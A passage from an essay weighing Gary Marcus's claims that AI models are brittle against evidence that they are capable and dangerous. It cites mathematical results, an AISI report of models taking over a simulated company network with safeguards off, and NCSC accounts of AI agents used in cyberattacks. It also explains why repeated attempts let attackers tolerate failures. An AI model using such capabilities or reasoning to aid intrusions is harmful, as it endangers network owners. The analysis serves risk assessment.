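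OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. By 10 October another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that such models can only repeat what they have seen. The problems were open, so the model could not have memorised published solutions. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so its success was not mostly luck in a search for exceptions. The lack of reported progress on 91% of the problems is not a sign of brittleness, because human experts had not solved them either. The model also proved hundreds of new results despite making the sign error, the sort of slip that critics might take as a lack of understanding.

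Marcus was more cautious in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026). He wrote that the system might be a real step toward AGI, or might just exploit Lean and artificial training data in a field where answers are easy to check. He argued that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its method for anyone to tell. That complaint is fair, because only ten of the proofs came with the prompts that produced them.

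Marcus developed the point in November, after the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus called the result amazing but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. The proof also relied on Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics. Biology and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which did not lead to much outside chess.

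The comparison is poor in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and operates a computer. But METR found that models did worse on tasks that a program can't score, which supports Marcus's concern about checkable answers. The mathematics is strong evidence against the claim that models are generally unable to solve new problems, but much weaker evidence that they can do so in fields without a checker.

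### Dangerous without being general

In the 2025 essay, Marcus treats unreliability as a reason for concern, not as a sign that fears of AI are premature, and writes "good luck" to anyone who hopes to reach safety without reliability. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he accuses the leading laboratories of doing something "irreversible and incredibly dangerous" without public consent. A month later he warned on television that AI would cost lives (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

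He does reject predictions of human extinction by 2030, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). But the reason he gives in the boycott essay is that people are geographically spread out, genetically diverse and resilient, and that argument would be equally strong if models never failed at a puzzle.

Even if brittleness showed that a system was not general, the system could still be dangerous. Harm depends on what a system can do where people use it, and its worst failures may occur in other situations. KataGo, for example, played superhuman Go but lost to an attacker that amateurs could beat. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. However, Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's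 hardened cyber range* that the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models extra starting access.

The same model, GPT-6 Astra, failed every maze with an unexplained switch. Anyone who judged its abilities by those mazes would have badly underestimated what it could do to a computer network.

OpenAI defines its threshold for "Critical" cyber capability similarly. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, and the definition makes no exception for a model that also makes silly mistakes.

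### When unreliability adds to the danger

In some kinds of misuse, an attacker can tolerate a high failure rate because only one attempt needs to succeed. The relevant measure is then pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If attempts are independent, a method that works 5% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 tries. Failures take time and money, but they don't prevent the attack unless they alert a defender or the model makes the same mistake every time.

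Some evidence of this comes from real incidents. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes an account by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre of attacks that used AI agents. The agents exploited no new weaknesses and had only common tools, yet they put some services out of action and gave attackers a foothold in some systems. The difference was that attackers could work faster, more persistently and at lower cost.

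Repetition works against someone who relies on a system, because even a rare mistake becomes likely over many uses. People might never use a weak system for an important task, but a capable one can do well enough on ordinary cases that they stop checking its work, and then fail on an unusual case. This is the best argument that systems that are both capable and unreliable pose a danger of their own.

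Brittleness offers some protection against a plan that needs many correct steps in a row and allows no second try. The amount of protection depends on the error rate, which has fallen quickly on long software tasks, so it would be unwise to count on it lasting.

People can worry about powerful AI without believing that the models are reliable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defended the value of OpenAI's mathematical results in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In the same post, he urged mathematicians and computer scientists to pressure AI companies over the pace of progress and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

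### What would count against each side

Marcus has named some evidence that could count against his view. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the robustness of Astra's abilities the key question. He also mentions ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on at the end of 2024. As of September 2026, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them. If models begin to complete such tasks, especially ones whose results a program can't check, it will be much harder to argue that this approach can't lead to general intelligence.

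It is harder to tell which side other evidence supports. Marcus found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that Astra built explicit symbolic models of the ARC-AGI-3 games, because he had long argued that AI needs them. But if a language model learned to build them through further training, its success also counts against his doubts about language models. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about Astra to settle which reading is better. The claim that networks fail outside their training distribution cannot be refuted if people decide that a problem was inside the distribution only after a model solves it. Sceptics would need to say beforehand which problems they regard as outside it.

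People who expect brittleness to fade would have to reconsider if successive models kept improving on standard tests but stopped improving on new versions of those tests, altered in ways that shouldn't make them harder. That pattern would be much better evidence of a lasting limit than any single failure.

The case that brittle models are dangerous would be weaker if the models that took over AISI's range failed when the network's layout changed slightly or when defenders responded. AISI could test this by running the same models on several altered versions of the network, with and without active defenders. The most useful evidence about the danger to people who rely on these systems would be records of how often operators catch a model's mistakes before they cause harm.
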